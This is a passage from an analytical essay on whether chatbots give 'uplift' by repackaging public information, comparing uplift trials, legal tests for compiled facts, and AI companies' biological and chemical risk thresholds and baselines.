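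Written tests leave out manual work, so they may overestimate how much a chatbot would help with the whole process. A trial of a few laboratory tasks may underestimate that help because it leaves out planning and finding supplies, where a chatbot might be more useful.

The models have also changed since the two main trials of novices. Both trials mostly used models from the first half of 2025, although Hong and colleagues added GPT-5 for the last two weeks. By late 2026, openly available models working without a human scored more than 50% on the text questions of the revised virology test. Novices using the 2025 models had scored 28%, but on an earlier selection of questions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Even so, a new trial could well find a larger effect.

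An experiment with a better model would not necessarily find proportionally larger uplift. Novices often failed to get the best out of the models they had in 2025, and in the laboratory, those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. If the main obstacle is the user's lack of skill at asking questions or handling equipment, a better model will help only as far as it removes that obstacle.

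The table lists the main results. The Virology Capabilities Test is there for contrast, because it measures the models without a user.

| Study | Baseline | Outcome | Sense of "new" tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Internet | No significant difference between plans by 15 teams | Practical, for written plans |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Internet | At most a mild, inconclusive gain among 100 people | Practical, for written tasks |
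| Anthropic, 2025 | No model | Scores 2.53 times as high with Claude Opus 4 (1.82 in another account) | Practical, for written plans |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Internet without AI | Odds of a correct answer 4.16 times as high (2.63 to 6.87) | Practical, for written and programming tasks |
| Hong and colleagues, 2026 | Internet without AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models and 6.6% without; estimated ratio for a typical task 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Practical, for laboratory work |
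| Gupta and colleagues, 2026 | Search engine | No material uplift in biology | Practical, for written plans |
| Virology Capabilities Test, revised version, 2026 | Human experts | Best open model 56%, experts 21% | None directly, because no user takes part |

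## How do laws and company thresholds define "new"?

Laws and company thresholds have no common definition of "new". Long before language models existed, American lawmakers, officials and judges had to decide whether a compilation of known facts counts as new, and they chose different tests for patents, state secrets and privacy. AI companies now publish their own definitions to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Like the uplift experiments, these definitions mostly concern what a model enables people to do, rather than whether its answers contain unpublished facts.

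### One earlier document or several

An inventor can patent only something new, so patent examiners compare each application with the prior art, which is roughly everything that was already public. US law sets two tests. An invention fails the novelty test only if a single earlier document or product contains every element of it. It fails the obviousness test if someone with ordinary skill in the field would have found it obvious given the prior art, and for this test the examiner may combine several documents.

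Suppose someone applies for a patent on a washing machine that looks up the hardness of the local water and sets its own descaling schedule. One earlier article describes a washing machine with an adjustable schedule, and another describes a boiler that looks up water hardness. The machine passes the novelty test because neither article describes all of it. But an examiner could still reject it as obvious if an ordinary engineer would have had a reason to combine the two ideas.

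The novelty test resembles the weaker reading of the epistemic sense, which counts a statement as new if no single source contains it. The obviousness test doesn't exactly match any of the three senses. It allows for limited ability, because it depends on what an ordinary skilled person would have thought of, but it assumes perfect access to the relevant documents, which an actual inventor would first have to find. In *In re Winslow* (1966), a US patent court pictured the inventor working in his shop with those documents hanging on the walls around him.

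An invention made entirely of known parts can be patented. In *United States v. Adams* (1966), the Supreme Court upheld a patent on a battery whose components were all familiar, because the combination worked in a way experts had not expected. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), it rejected a patent claim for an adjustable car pedal combined with an electronic sensor, because a skilled engineer would have seen the benefit of combining them. The Court added that an invention is not obvious merely because each of its elements was known, since nearly all inventions are "combinations of what, in some sense, is already known".

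Patent courts have also had to decide when a document is public. In 1986 the federal appeals court for patents held that a single doctoral thesis in a German university library was part of the prior art, because the library had catalogued it. In 1989 it held that three student theses at Reed College in Oregon were not prior art. Anyone could have read them, but they were indexed only by author's name, so someone researching the subject had no practical way to find them. A sceptic who calls something public because it exists in some archive is therefore using a looser standard than this court did.

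### Secrets made of unclassified parts

Executive Order 13526 sets the rules for classifying US government information. President Obama signed it in December 2009, and no president had replaced it by mid-2025. Section 1.7(e) lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an association or relationship that the individual items do not. That connection must also meet the order's usual standards for classification, including that officials have reason to expect that disclosing it would damage national security.

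Suppose an unclassified invoice shows that a caterer delivers 900 meals a day to a government site, and an unclassified contract shows that everyone there gets three meals a day. Together they reveal that 300 people are at the site, a number that appears in neither document. If that number were sensitive enough, officials could classify a file containing both documents.

This test is close to the weaker reading of the epistemic sense and to what Williams and Beer call synergy. It doesn't cover compilations that only save time. A folder of a hundred unclassified invoices might save a spy weeks of work, but officials could not classify it under this section unless the invoices together revealed something they don't reveal individually.

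The order applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls. It doesn't prevent a private citizen from working out the same number from newspapers, and it gives officials no power over a chatbot's answer that draws only on public sources. Unclassified documents are not necessarily public, so some of the compilations the order covers contain facts that an outsider could not have collected.

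### A criminal record in one place

The Supreme Court considered convenience in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). A CBS journalist and the Reporters Committee had asked the FBI for the criminal records of four members of a family whose company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. The FBI released the records of the three who had died but withheld the fourth member's. The journalists limited their request to matters of public record, such as arrests and convictions that courts or police had already made public.

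The appeals court held that the man had little privacy interest in facts that were already public, an argument much like the sceptics' argument about chatbots. The Supreme Court disagreed and ruled for the FBI. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that there was a vast difference between records scattered across the country's courthouses and police stations and "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". He described the scattered records as being in "practical obscurity". He also pointed out that the journalists would have had no reason to ask the FBI for the summary if it had been freely available.

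The compiled record mattered because it would have made learning about the man much easier, even if public files already contained every fact in it and every relationship between those facts. This is the practical sense of "new", and the baseline is a diligent search of local archives. That baseline has since changed because many courts have put their records online, so a search that once took months of travel may now take an afternoon.

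The ruling is about what a government agency must hand over on request, and it does not forbid a private researcher from visiting the courthouses and writing the same summary. But it shows that judges can accept that every item is public and still treat the collection as something different.

### An article from public sources

In *United States v. Progressive* (1979), the government tried to stop a magazine from publishing freelance journalist Howard Morland's article about the hydrogen bomb. The magazine argued that the article disclosed no secrets because the information was already in the public domain and available to any diligent reader.

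The government agreed that some of the information was public but denied that all of it was. It also argued that the danger lay in concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". On this view, the government could restrict even facts that were already public if someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" them in a way that made them dangerous.

In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren, of a federal district court in Wisconsin, temporarily banned publication of the article. He concluded that it contained concepts he could not find in the public realm, so his decision did not depend only on the argument about synthesis. He doubted that the article could serve as a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a country move faster by avoiding "blind alleys". The radio restorer gets a similar practical benefit from a guide that leaves out the irrelevant pages.

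In September another newspaper published a letter containing similar information and the government dropped the case, so no higher court decided whether synthesis alone could have justified the ban. The magazine printed the article in November. Warren's ruling was a preliminary decision by a single trial judge, so it is a useful record of the arguments but a weak precedent. It also relied on the Atomic Energy Act, a special law about nuclear weapons that, unlike Executive Order 13526, can restrict information even if a private person produced it.

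### OpenAI's thresholds

AI companies use thresholds to decide what to do with their own models. OpenAI first published its rules in December 2023 and was still applying them in 2026. The current version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two levels for biological and chemical risks, High and Critical. If a model reaches High, the company requires safeguards against misuse before releasing it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI says it will halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

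OpenAI tracks a risk in this way only if it meets five criteria. One is that the outcome is "net new", meaning that people could not already achieve it without advanced AI, using existing tools such as those of 2021. An outcome can also be net new because of its scale, its cost or who achieves it, so a known result qualifies if it becomes possible for a new group of people or at a much lower price. This definition closely matches the practical sense of "new".

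A model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background. "Counterfactual assistance" means uplift, measured against what novices could do with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021.

The person in OpenAI's definition is a novice, with a novice's skill and ability to recognise a useful page. "Unlimited access" to the internet of 2021 may seem to favour the sceptics, because it would let that person open every public web page, but it would not make them any less of a novice. If OpenAI had meant the ideal reader of information theory, it would have had little reason to mention novices.

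OpenAI gives no figure for how much assistance counts as meaningful, so two evaluators could agree that a chatbot raised novices' chance of success from 2% to 4% and still disagree about whether it had reached the High threshold.

A model reaches Critical, OpenAI's highest level, if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat or if, given suitable equipment, it can carry out the whole process of developing a threat without human intervention. In the second case, the threat may be one that governments already regulate, so even this level does not always require anything scientifically new.

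California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risk from information that a model outputs if that information is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model (a large, general-purpose AI model). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with such laws in California and the European Union. It sorts models into three tiers, and the upper two repeat the definitions of High and Critical.

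The lowest tier is for models that offer at most a minimal advantage over public information or search engines, or that help experts only slightly. One example is a model that "aggregates publicly available information within distinct domains". A middle-tier model gives accurate, detailed help that a non-specialist would find difficult to get from the open internet or manuals. Because OpenAI wrote "difficult" rather than "impossible", an answer can reach the middle tier even if every fact in it is online.

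The examples leave some cases unclear. They include collecting facts within a field but not combining facts from different fields, as Don Swanson did with fish oil and Raynaud's disease. They also put step-by-step guidance in the lowest tier. But the general definitions depend on the help a novice gets, so they would put the model in the middle tier if such guidance is exactly what a beginner needs.

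### Novel weapons and non-novel information

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also has two chemical and biological thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns non-novel weapons. A model reaches this threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. CB-2 concerns novel weapons and better-equipped users.

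| Threshold | Weapon or threat | Who gets the help | Stated baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, OpenAI | Known | Novices with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |
| Critical, OpenAI | Novel, or already regulated if the model does all the work | Experts, or nobody | None |
| CB-1, Anthropic | Non-novel | People with basic technical backgrounds | None |
| CB-2, Anthropic | Novel | Well-resourced teams | Best AI models of 2023 |

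In these definitions, "novel" describes the weapon, not the information. In a baking analogy, a chatbot might teach a beginner to bake a baguette using only published recipes. The beginner can do something new, but neither the bread nor the information is novel. An experienced baker might ask the same chatbot to combine two findings about flour and end up with a novel loaf, even though both findings were already published. Or a retired baker might reveal an unpublished trick for ordinary baguettes, which is new information about a familiar product.

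A chatbot can therefore reach CB-1 or High using only published facts, if they help the user enough. In principle, it could also reach CB-2 or Critical by combining them. Someone who reads "non-novel" as "merely repackaged" would wrongly conclude that Anthropic regards CB-1 help as harmless.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes the danger from known weapons as uplift that goes "well beyond what's currently available on the public internet". This probably means that people with the model do much better than people with only the internet, because the phrase describes the uplift, and the control group had internet access in the planning trial that Anthropic uses as evidence. This phrase, too, is easy to misread as a claim that the model knows facts that are missing from the internet.

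Anthropic's testing also counts help with published material. Its May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a report on tests of the model, describes what chemical specialists had found when testing an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. It was good at synthesising information from the literature, which would save a malicious user time, but it sometimes made careless mistakes that would lead to failure. The specialists were assessing how useful the synthesis was, not whether it contained an unpublished fact.

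### The rewording of CB-2

Anthropic's February 2026 threshold for novel weapons applied to models that could "significantly help" threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, obtain and use weapons whose damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19. The definition depended on the size of the damage and, apart from the heading, did not require the weapon to be novel.

Anthropic changed this in May. A model now reaches CB-2 only if it can replace the scarce human expertise that is the main barrier to developing novel weapons. A well-resourced team could use the model to complete the whole process without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists, whom it would otherwise need. In footnotes, Anthropic explains that such a team might have millions of dollars and recent doctoral graduates from leading programmes, and that "a small number" could mean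 hundreds.

Anthropic says on its policy page that the update "revises" the threshold to follow the threat of concern more closely. In the Opus 4.8 system card, however, the company calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant, and says its earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also apply to the new one.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, an analysis for his AI newsletter, Zvi Mowshowitz rejected the word "clarification". He argued that the old definition covered significant help of any kind, while the new one covers only the replacement of top specialists. That assumes a shortage of such people is the only obstacle that matters. He called the new threshold strictly harder to reach and the change a weakening of the policy.

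The wording mostly supports him. Suppose a team already includes a world-leading specialist, and a model lets the team finish in one year instead of three. That could count as significant help under the February definition, but it would not count under the May definition because the model has not replaced anyone. Anthropic says in the system card that it is uncertain how far a model like Opus 4.8 might speed up people who already have the expertise.

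But the new threshold isn't "strictly harder" to reach, because Anthropic also lowered the required severity. The February definition mentioned damage far beyond that of COVID-19, whereas a footnote to the new one requires only consequences "comparable to or worse than" those of COVID-19. A model that replaced scarce specialists in developing a weapon as damaging as COVID-19 could therefore reach the new threshold but not the old one.

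Mowshowitz was milder in *Anthropic Risk Report*, about the company's August 2026 assessment. He accepted the replacement of scarce experts as a reasonable main scenario but worried about considering only that one. He also expects companies to apply such definitions loosely. He thinks they would move the line if a model technically crossed it but seemed harmless, and would act as if a model had crossed it if the model was below the line but obviously dangerous.

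The new wording also makes CB-2 depend less on whether information is public. A leading specialist may have read the same papers as hundreds of colleagues and be valuable for judging which ideas are worth pursuing. Anthropic had concluded that Mythos Preview did not reach CB-2 because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and choosing between hypotheses. A model could improve at all three without learning any unpublished facts.

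### Why the baselines are years old

OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which include GPT-4. Help that GPT-4 could already give therefore counts toward OpenAI's High threshold but not toward CB-2.

A baseline fixed in the past keeps many small improvements from adding up unnoticed. Suppose 20 in 100 home bakers succeed with the tools of 2021, and each year's new chatbot raises the figure by 4 points. A company that reacts only to increases of 10 points or more would never react if it compared each chatbot with the previous one. If it compared each one with the 2021 tools, it would react to the third chatbot, which brings the total increase to 12 points.

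A fixed baseline can also give a model too much credit. Suppose better baking videos, made without AI, have raised the success rate without a chatbot from 20% in 2021 to 26% today. Bakers with the third chatbot succeed 32% of the time, which is 12 points above the 2021 rate but only 6 points above today's rate without AI. A randomised trial today would find the 6-point difference. Nobody can give a control group the internet of 2021, so a company has to estimate the other 6 points.

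When a company expresses a threshold as a ratio, the choice of control group also affects whether a model can reach it. In its planning trial, Anthropic set a threshold of 2.8 times the control group's score. The control group averaged 25%, so people with the model would have had to average 70%. With Claude Opus 4, they averaged 63%. If people with only the internet had averaged 40%, even perfect plans from people with the model would have scored only 2.5 times as high, so no model could have reached the threshold.

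In its February report, Anthropic separately assesses how much its models add to the risk from competitors' models, and how high the risk would be if every developer had similar models and safeguards. A new model could add almost nothing to what other companies offer and still help a great deal compared with 2021.

### The latest determinations

By the autumn of 2026, Anthropic treated its leading models as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. It reported this for Claude Opus 5, and found that the later Claude Opus 5.5 did not reach CB-2 either.

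A company can treat a model as having reached a threshold without proving that it has. Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards in 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out the need for them, although the trial result was below 2.8. OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, its first system to get High safeguards in biology. It said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A sceptic can fairly say that these decisions do not demonstrate uplift. They also do not suggest that the models had revealed anything unpublished, and neither threshold requires a model to do so.

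The companies also do not always measure what their definitions describe. CB-1 is about how much a model helps people, but Anthropic ran no trials with human participants for Opus 4.8 because it was generally less capable than Mythos Preview. Anthropic instead used automated tests of the model alone. Some of the tests relevant to CB-2 used a partner company's unpublished data, which rules out memorised answers but does not show what a team could do with the model's help.

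## Does the repackaging argument show that there is no uplift?

The repackaging argument does not show that there is no uplift, because it starts from what public sources contain and ends with what people can do. Companies' thresholds don't settle the matter, since a company may define a threshold however it likes. It is more useful to write the argument out as three premises:

1. Everything true and useful that a chatbot says is in public sources.
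2. What is in public sources is available to the user.
3. Giving people what is already available to them adds nothing to what they can do.

If all three premises are true, and the words keep the same meaning throughout, a chatbot provides no uplift. In January 2024, the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology made a shorter version of the argument that went directly from the first premise to the conclusion. In a passage that Peppin and colleagues quote, it concluded that language models did not significantly increase the risk of someone creating a biological weapon, because they "do not provide new information" beyond what is already on the internet.

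An online journey planner contains only timetables that railway companies have published, yet it can help someone get from Lisbon to Warsaw who would have given up on half a dozen national timetables in different languages. The repackaging argument would wrongly imply that the planner is useless because its information was already public.

### Is everything a chatbot says in public sources?

This premise could mean that each thing a chatbot says appears in some public source, or only that it follows from all the public sources together. The data processing inequality supports the second, weaker claim for a chatbot whose only contact with the world is through public sources. Actual chatbots may also draw on unpublished information from users and paid specialists. Amodei's claim that certain key steps were never online also challenges the premise.

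The stronger claim is false for some answers. No source contained GPT-6 Astra's disproofs of Erdős's conjectures before the model produced them, although they followed from accepted mathematics. But the claim is probably true of most everyday answers, such as an explanation of a washing machine's error code.

A sceptic can therefore make the weaker claim and allow for a few exceptions. The premise is then fairly secure, but it does not establish whether a person could get the same answer from the sources.

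### Is it available to the user?

In one sense, information is available if nothing prevents people from reading it, so public information is available to everyone by definition. In a more demanding sense, information is available to a person only if they have it or could easily find, recognise and understand it. In this second sense, the premise is a claim about particular people, and it is often false. Thomas Bloom, for example, did not have the solutions to several Erdős problems until GPT-5 found the papers.

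When an answer depends on several sources, a person must also combine them. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that getting a synthesised answer to a typed question is very different from "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself".

A sceptic may reply that a determined person would keep trying. This is reasonable, since someone planning a serious crime might spend months on it, while participants in many experiments have only hours. Extra time may be one reason people without a model kept up better with those who had one in the eight-week laboratory trial than on written problems. But the reply turns the premise into a testable prediction about how long people would take without a chatbot.

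### Does available material add nothing to what people can do?

Another copy of information usually adds little for someone who has already found and understood it. But a reminder at the right moment can still help, as the surgical checklist probably did with antibiotics.

If "available" means only that anyone may read something, this premise is false, as the journey planner shows. The truth of the second and third premises therefore depends on what the word means:

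| Meaning of "available" | "What is in public sources is available to the user" | "What is available adds nothing to what people can do" |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may read it | True | False, because finding, understanding or combining it may be the main difficulty |
| The user has it or could easily get it | False for many users | Mostly true |

The argument seems convincing if a reader takes the word in its first sense in one premise and its second sense in the other. A sceptic may shift the meaning of "new" in a similar way, by showing that an answer contains nothing new to the public record and concluding that it contains nothing new to the user.

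For some people, both premises are true in the more demanding sense. A German speaker who has the washing machine's German manual gets no uplift from an English translation. The argument works for users like her, but someone has to find out how many there are and for which tasks.

### Five kinds of answer

The same chatbot answer can be new in one of the three senses but not in another. The table assumes that the answer is accurate and that, except in the last row, it draws only on public sources.

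| Answer | Information-theoretic sense | Epistemic sense | Practical sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copied passage | Not new, because the source contains all of it | Not new, because the source states it | New to someone who would not have found the passage, but not to someone who already had it |
| A translation | Not new, because it carries no more information than the original | Not new, because the original states it | New to someone who cannot read the original and has no other easy way to translate it |
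| A summary of many papers | Not new, because it can keep or lose information from the papers but cannot add any | Not new if it repeats their findings; new on the weaker reading if it gives a justified overall result that none of them states | New to someone who could not have read all the papers in time, if it keeps what they need |
| An inference no source states | Not new, because the sources together already contain its information about the world | New on the weaker reading if it is justified; new on the strict reading only if nobody had known it | New if the person could not easily have worked it out and can use it |
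| A result needing a new experiment | New once someone does the experiment, if the sources left the result uncertain | New if the experiment justifies it and nobody already knew it | New only to someone who can use it |

A chatbot can provide uplift even when it only copies a passage, which is the plainest form of repackaging. Suppose a sailor needs to free a jammed winch on a 1970s boat, and the only description of how to do it is on page 212 of a scanned magazine. If a chatbot reproduces the paragraph, she gets instructions that she might not have found in an hour of searching. Measuring the winch's weight to the nearest milligram would produce new information but wouldn't help her free it.

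So an answer can be new in the practical sense even if it is not new in the information-theoretic or epistemic sense. Evidence that a chatbot helped a novice therefore does not show that it discovered anything.

### The substitution test

Sceptics have a better argument, which does not depend on where the information came from. *Propaganda or Science* (2023), an online essay, examines a policy paper that it describes as arguing for a ban on powerful open-source language models, which anyone can download and run. The essay concludes that none of the paper's citations on biological risk supports a ban well.

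The essay proposes two tests for such evidence. One, the "principle of substitution", requires evidence that language models can or will provide information that people cannot easily get from other sources, such as textbooks or online videos. In the essay's example, there would be no point in stopping a chatbot from explaining how to make gunpowder, because an encyclopaedia already does. A model adds no danger if a person can replace it with another source with "only a little inconvenience".

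This is a test of practical novelty, because inconvenience depends on the person and the task. It also covers cases where every fact is public but hard to get. An encyclopaedia might be a good substitute for a chatbot's recipe but a poor one for its explanation of why the cook's sauce has gone lumpy. Applying the test therefore means comparing everything the chatbot does for the user, including answering follow-up questions, with what the other source does.

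The essay applies the test to Anthropic's 2023 statement that its models could speed up misuse compared with the internet alone. Experts had spent more than 150 hours trying to get dangerous information from the company's models. The essay asks whether they had also spent 150 hours looking for it online, and whether the comparison would change if a malicious person had textbooks and journal subscriptions. It accepts the company's judgement as "more than zero evidence", but objects that nobody outside the company could see the data. The two questions call for a control group and a clearly described baseline, and checking whether the facts were public would not provide either.

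### The blocker test

The essay's "blocker principle" requires evidence that missing information is a significant obstacle to the task. In the essay's comparison case, the atomic bomb, the main obstacle is probably getting refined uranium rather than understanding the physics, and governments can control uranium without censoring textbooks. According to the essay, if lack of knowledge accounts for only 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a language model can remove at most that 0.1%.

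A chatbot can save only a small percentage of the time a project takes and still make the project possible. Suppose a choir wants to perform a forgotten cantata. Rehearsals will take 999 hours, and finding the score will take one hour if someone knows which archive has it. A chatbot that names the archive then saves at most 0.1% of the time. But if nobody knows where the score is, the choir cannot perform the cantata without the chatbot's help, even though the chatbot still removes only one small task.

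This example is consistent with the essay's main point. If only one choir in a thousand can sing the piece, sending the score to all thousand will lead to about one performance. Lack of the same information may be the last obstacle for one group and irrelevant to another. Uplift therefore has to be assessed for particular kinds of user, because an average over everyone can hide a large effect on a few.

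Peppin and colleagues make a similar point about biology. Getting information is usually an early stage, and a malicious person would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. They cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the necessary skills and access to materials. Those people, who are the most likely to be able to use good instructions, probably have the least need for basic ones. Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were therefore more worried about sophisticated users of AI than about novices.

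Motive can be another obstacle. Transformer notes that US universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. This suggests that most people with the knowledge do not want to misuse it. The comparison does not show how many people have the motive and lack only the knowledge, the number that would matter most for a chatbot's effect.

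### From contents to measurement

Peppin and colleagues ask whether language models increase access to information beyond what is already *easily* available. Like the essay, they accept that a model could be of practical use without supplying a new fact, but they find the evidence for this weak. They compare four studies of how language models might help people plan an attack. One had no internet control group, so it could not show whether the models added anything to what a search engine provides. RAND and OpenAI did include that comparison and found no statistically significant uplift. Anthropic's report on Claude 3 mentioned "minor uplift" but gave too little detail to judge whether it was significant.

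The evidence is limited in other ways too. The same contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in all three studies that used the internet as a comparison, and none of the four studies followed participants beyond information and planning. These limits weaken the evidence against uplift as well as the evidence for it.

The Biotechnology Commission's sentence combines two claims that need different evidence. Trials can test whether models increase what people can do, but testing whether models provide new information requires comparing their answers with public sources.

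Later trials have strengthened the evidence on written tasks, where some found large effects, but the evidence on the whole process remains thin. Peppin and colleagues want researchers to study how models affect every stage of it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one way to do this. Researchers break a scenario into parameters, estimate each one for a world without language models, and then estimate how much the models add. They base the first estimates on historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment. The method makes assumptions visible, but researchers can learn little from history because there have been so few biological attacks.

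The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most current evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing tools, which is the simpler comparison that the substitution test requires. It also warns that a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm a downloadable model might do later, because users can retrain it in ways that weaken its safeguards.

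### Would libraries count too?

Someone might object that the practical sense is too broad, because libraries, search engines and reading glasses also enable people to do things they could not do before. They could argue that if a chatbot is dangerous because it makes public information easier to use, a good librarian must be dangerous too.

A library does give its users a great deal of information that is new in the practical sense, compared with having no library, and a search engine gives many people even more. Calling information new in this sense only describes what a tool adds to a given baseline. It does not imply that the tool is dangerous or that anyone should restrict it.

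The objection works against people who argue that a chatbot should be restricted simply because it provides some uplift. They also have to show how much it helps with harmful tasks, how bad the harm could be, and what people would lose if it were restricted. *Propaganda or Science* emphasises the last of these. It points out that the 2001 anthrax letters killed five people, and argues that if open-source AI sped up cures for several cancers, it could be worth having even if it led to a hundred such attacks. People who fear much deadlier attacks would reject the comparison, but they would still need to weigh the benefits.

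There is also no sharp line between a search engine and a chatbot. The practical sense covers help with things a person could otherwise do only at "much greater cost", and people can reasonably disagree about what counts as "much". Even if a tool only saves time, the amount matters. Cutting a task from ten hours to nine may make no difference to whether someone finishes it, but cutting it from a year to a week may persuade people to start.

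### Small chances and severe harms

The same uplift can be trivial or serious depending on what people use it for. Suppose 1,000 people attempt something, and a tool raises each person's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.2. The tool therefore adds $20 to the expected damage if each success breaks a $200 window, and $1 billion if each success causes $10 billion of damage.

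This is why an effect that would not matter for sourdough might matter for biological weapons. But no trial could measure an effect this small directly. Researchers would need roughly 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 1 in 10,000 and 2 in 10,000.

A claim of uplift needs evidence, however severe the harm would be. Multiplying an enormous harm by an invented probability can justify almost any restriction. If AI does not make the harm more likely, it adds no expected harm. But a sceptic cannot treat a non-significant result among 100 people as proof that AI does not raise the probability by one in ten thousand.

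### Should the baseline move?

Public sources and free tools change, so what counts as "already available" changes too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers choose between a standard fixed at some point in the past and an assessment of the additional risk from each model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish a baseline without modern AI from one that includes the riskiest models already available. They found that developers did not consistently say which baseline they used, and they warn that the second can hide a gradual rise in total risk.

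Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* that at least six of the thirteen organisations that had published safety frameworks by October 2025 referred in some way to risk relative to competitors' models. Meta's February 2025 framework had an especially demanding test, under which a model reached the critical threshold only if a specified threat "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally capable models, neither model would meet that condition, because a user could use the other one instead.

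The claim that a competitor's model already offers the same help is much like the repackaging argument, with another model in place of public sources. Williams and colleagues list conditions under which one company could weaken its safeguards to match a competitor's without increasing the risk of misuse. Malicious users would have to know that the other model could help them, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold.

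The same conditions are useful for comparing a chatbot with a web page. A person may not know the page exists or may find it hard to use. The page with a chatbot explaining it may also be more helpful than either alone.

Williams and colleagues illustrate the problem of shared responsibility with a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines. Exposure at any two would have been enough to cause his cancer, so each company could say that he would have become ill even if he had never worked at its mine. If that excused every company, nobody would be responsible. Some courts therefore hold all of them liable for failing to protect him.

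A moving baseline is still the right one for some decisions. If ten equally good journey planners are free online, closing one or releasing an eleventh would make little difference. But this does not show that journey planners are useless, because the baseline already includes them. Similarly, a sceptic who uses today's models as the baseline can argue that one more chatbot makes little difference, but not that chatbots make no difference.

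Whether anyone can withdraw the existing models also matters. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with others can be useful, but warns against relying on that comparison alone. A company can quickly shut off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one that people have downloaded. If each downloadable model became part of the baseline for the next, the permitted level of risk could keep rising.

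A limit on total risk would avoid the choice of baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that in aviation, the US regulator, rather than each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. But there is no comparable record of AI-assisted biological attacks from which to calculate such a frequency. Williams and colleagues say that absolute risk is generally harder to measure than the difference between two situations, which helps explain why developers use baselines.

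### Pointing to a known fact

The substitution test assumes that a user knows what to look for. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) considered cases in which the user does not. He defined an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One kind is an attention hazard, in which merely drawing attention to a powerful idea or piece of data increases the risk, even if the idea or data is already "known".

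Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so a malicious person has to search for one that would work. Pointing to a few promising options shortens the search. He concludes that discussing an idea can do further harm even when the idea is already public.

Pointing can help a lot, as a harmless example shows. Suppose only one of a library's 1,000 bread recipes suits a baker's damp flour and cold kitchen. If she tries them in random order, she will bake about 500 loaves on average before she finds it. If a friend hands her ten recipes that include the right one, the average falls to five or six. The friend has told her nothing that isn't in the library and hasn't reworded any recipe.

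A chatbot with good judgement could do the same for someone who asks which approach to a problem is most promising. Most uplift trials would miss this kind of help because the researchers choose the goal for both groups. To measure it, researchers would have to let participants choose among several harmless goals or methods and see whether those with a chatbot chose better.

Public discussion can also create attention hazards. Bostrom observed that if it concentrates on defending against one kind of attack, an adversary may conclude that this kind is worth trying. He also warned that clumsy attempts to hide an idea can make it seem valuable. Newspaper stories about AI and biological weapons might therefore draw attention in the same way, and so might a chatbot that conspicuously refuses certain questions.

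Batalis suggested that chatbots might also encourage people by making a difficult task seem achievable. *Propaganda or Science* replies to a similar suggestion in another paper by asking why chatbots would do this more than online videos, textbooks or community laboratories that teach beginners. This is also a question about uplift over a baseline, but in how many people try rather than how many succeed.

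### If each sense were the only test

If a regulator tested only whether a chatbot's answers contained new information in the information-theoretic sense, the chatbot could translate, explain and combine every public source and still pass. It would fail if it listed new thermometer readings, even if nobody could use them.

The strict epistemic sense would count discoveries as new, including mathematical proofs that give nobody a dangerous ability, but would exclude old knowledge that a chatbot gave to many more people. The weaker reading would count an original synthesis, but might stop counting it if someone found a forgotten dissertation that stated the same conclusion. That finding should be irrelevant, because the user had never heard of the dissertation and could do exactly as much as before.

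The practical sense comes closest to what people want to know about uplift, but it misses discoveries that nobody can use yet. It also doesn't distinguish between sources of help, which matters when deciding how to respond. If a chatbot reveals an unpublished fact, removing that fact from its answers may keep it secret. If the fact is on a public website, removing it can only make people search for it themselves, and the benefit depends on how many of them would fail to find it.
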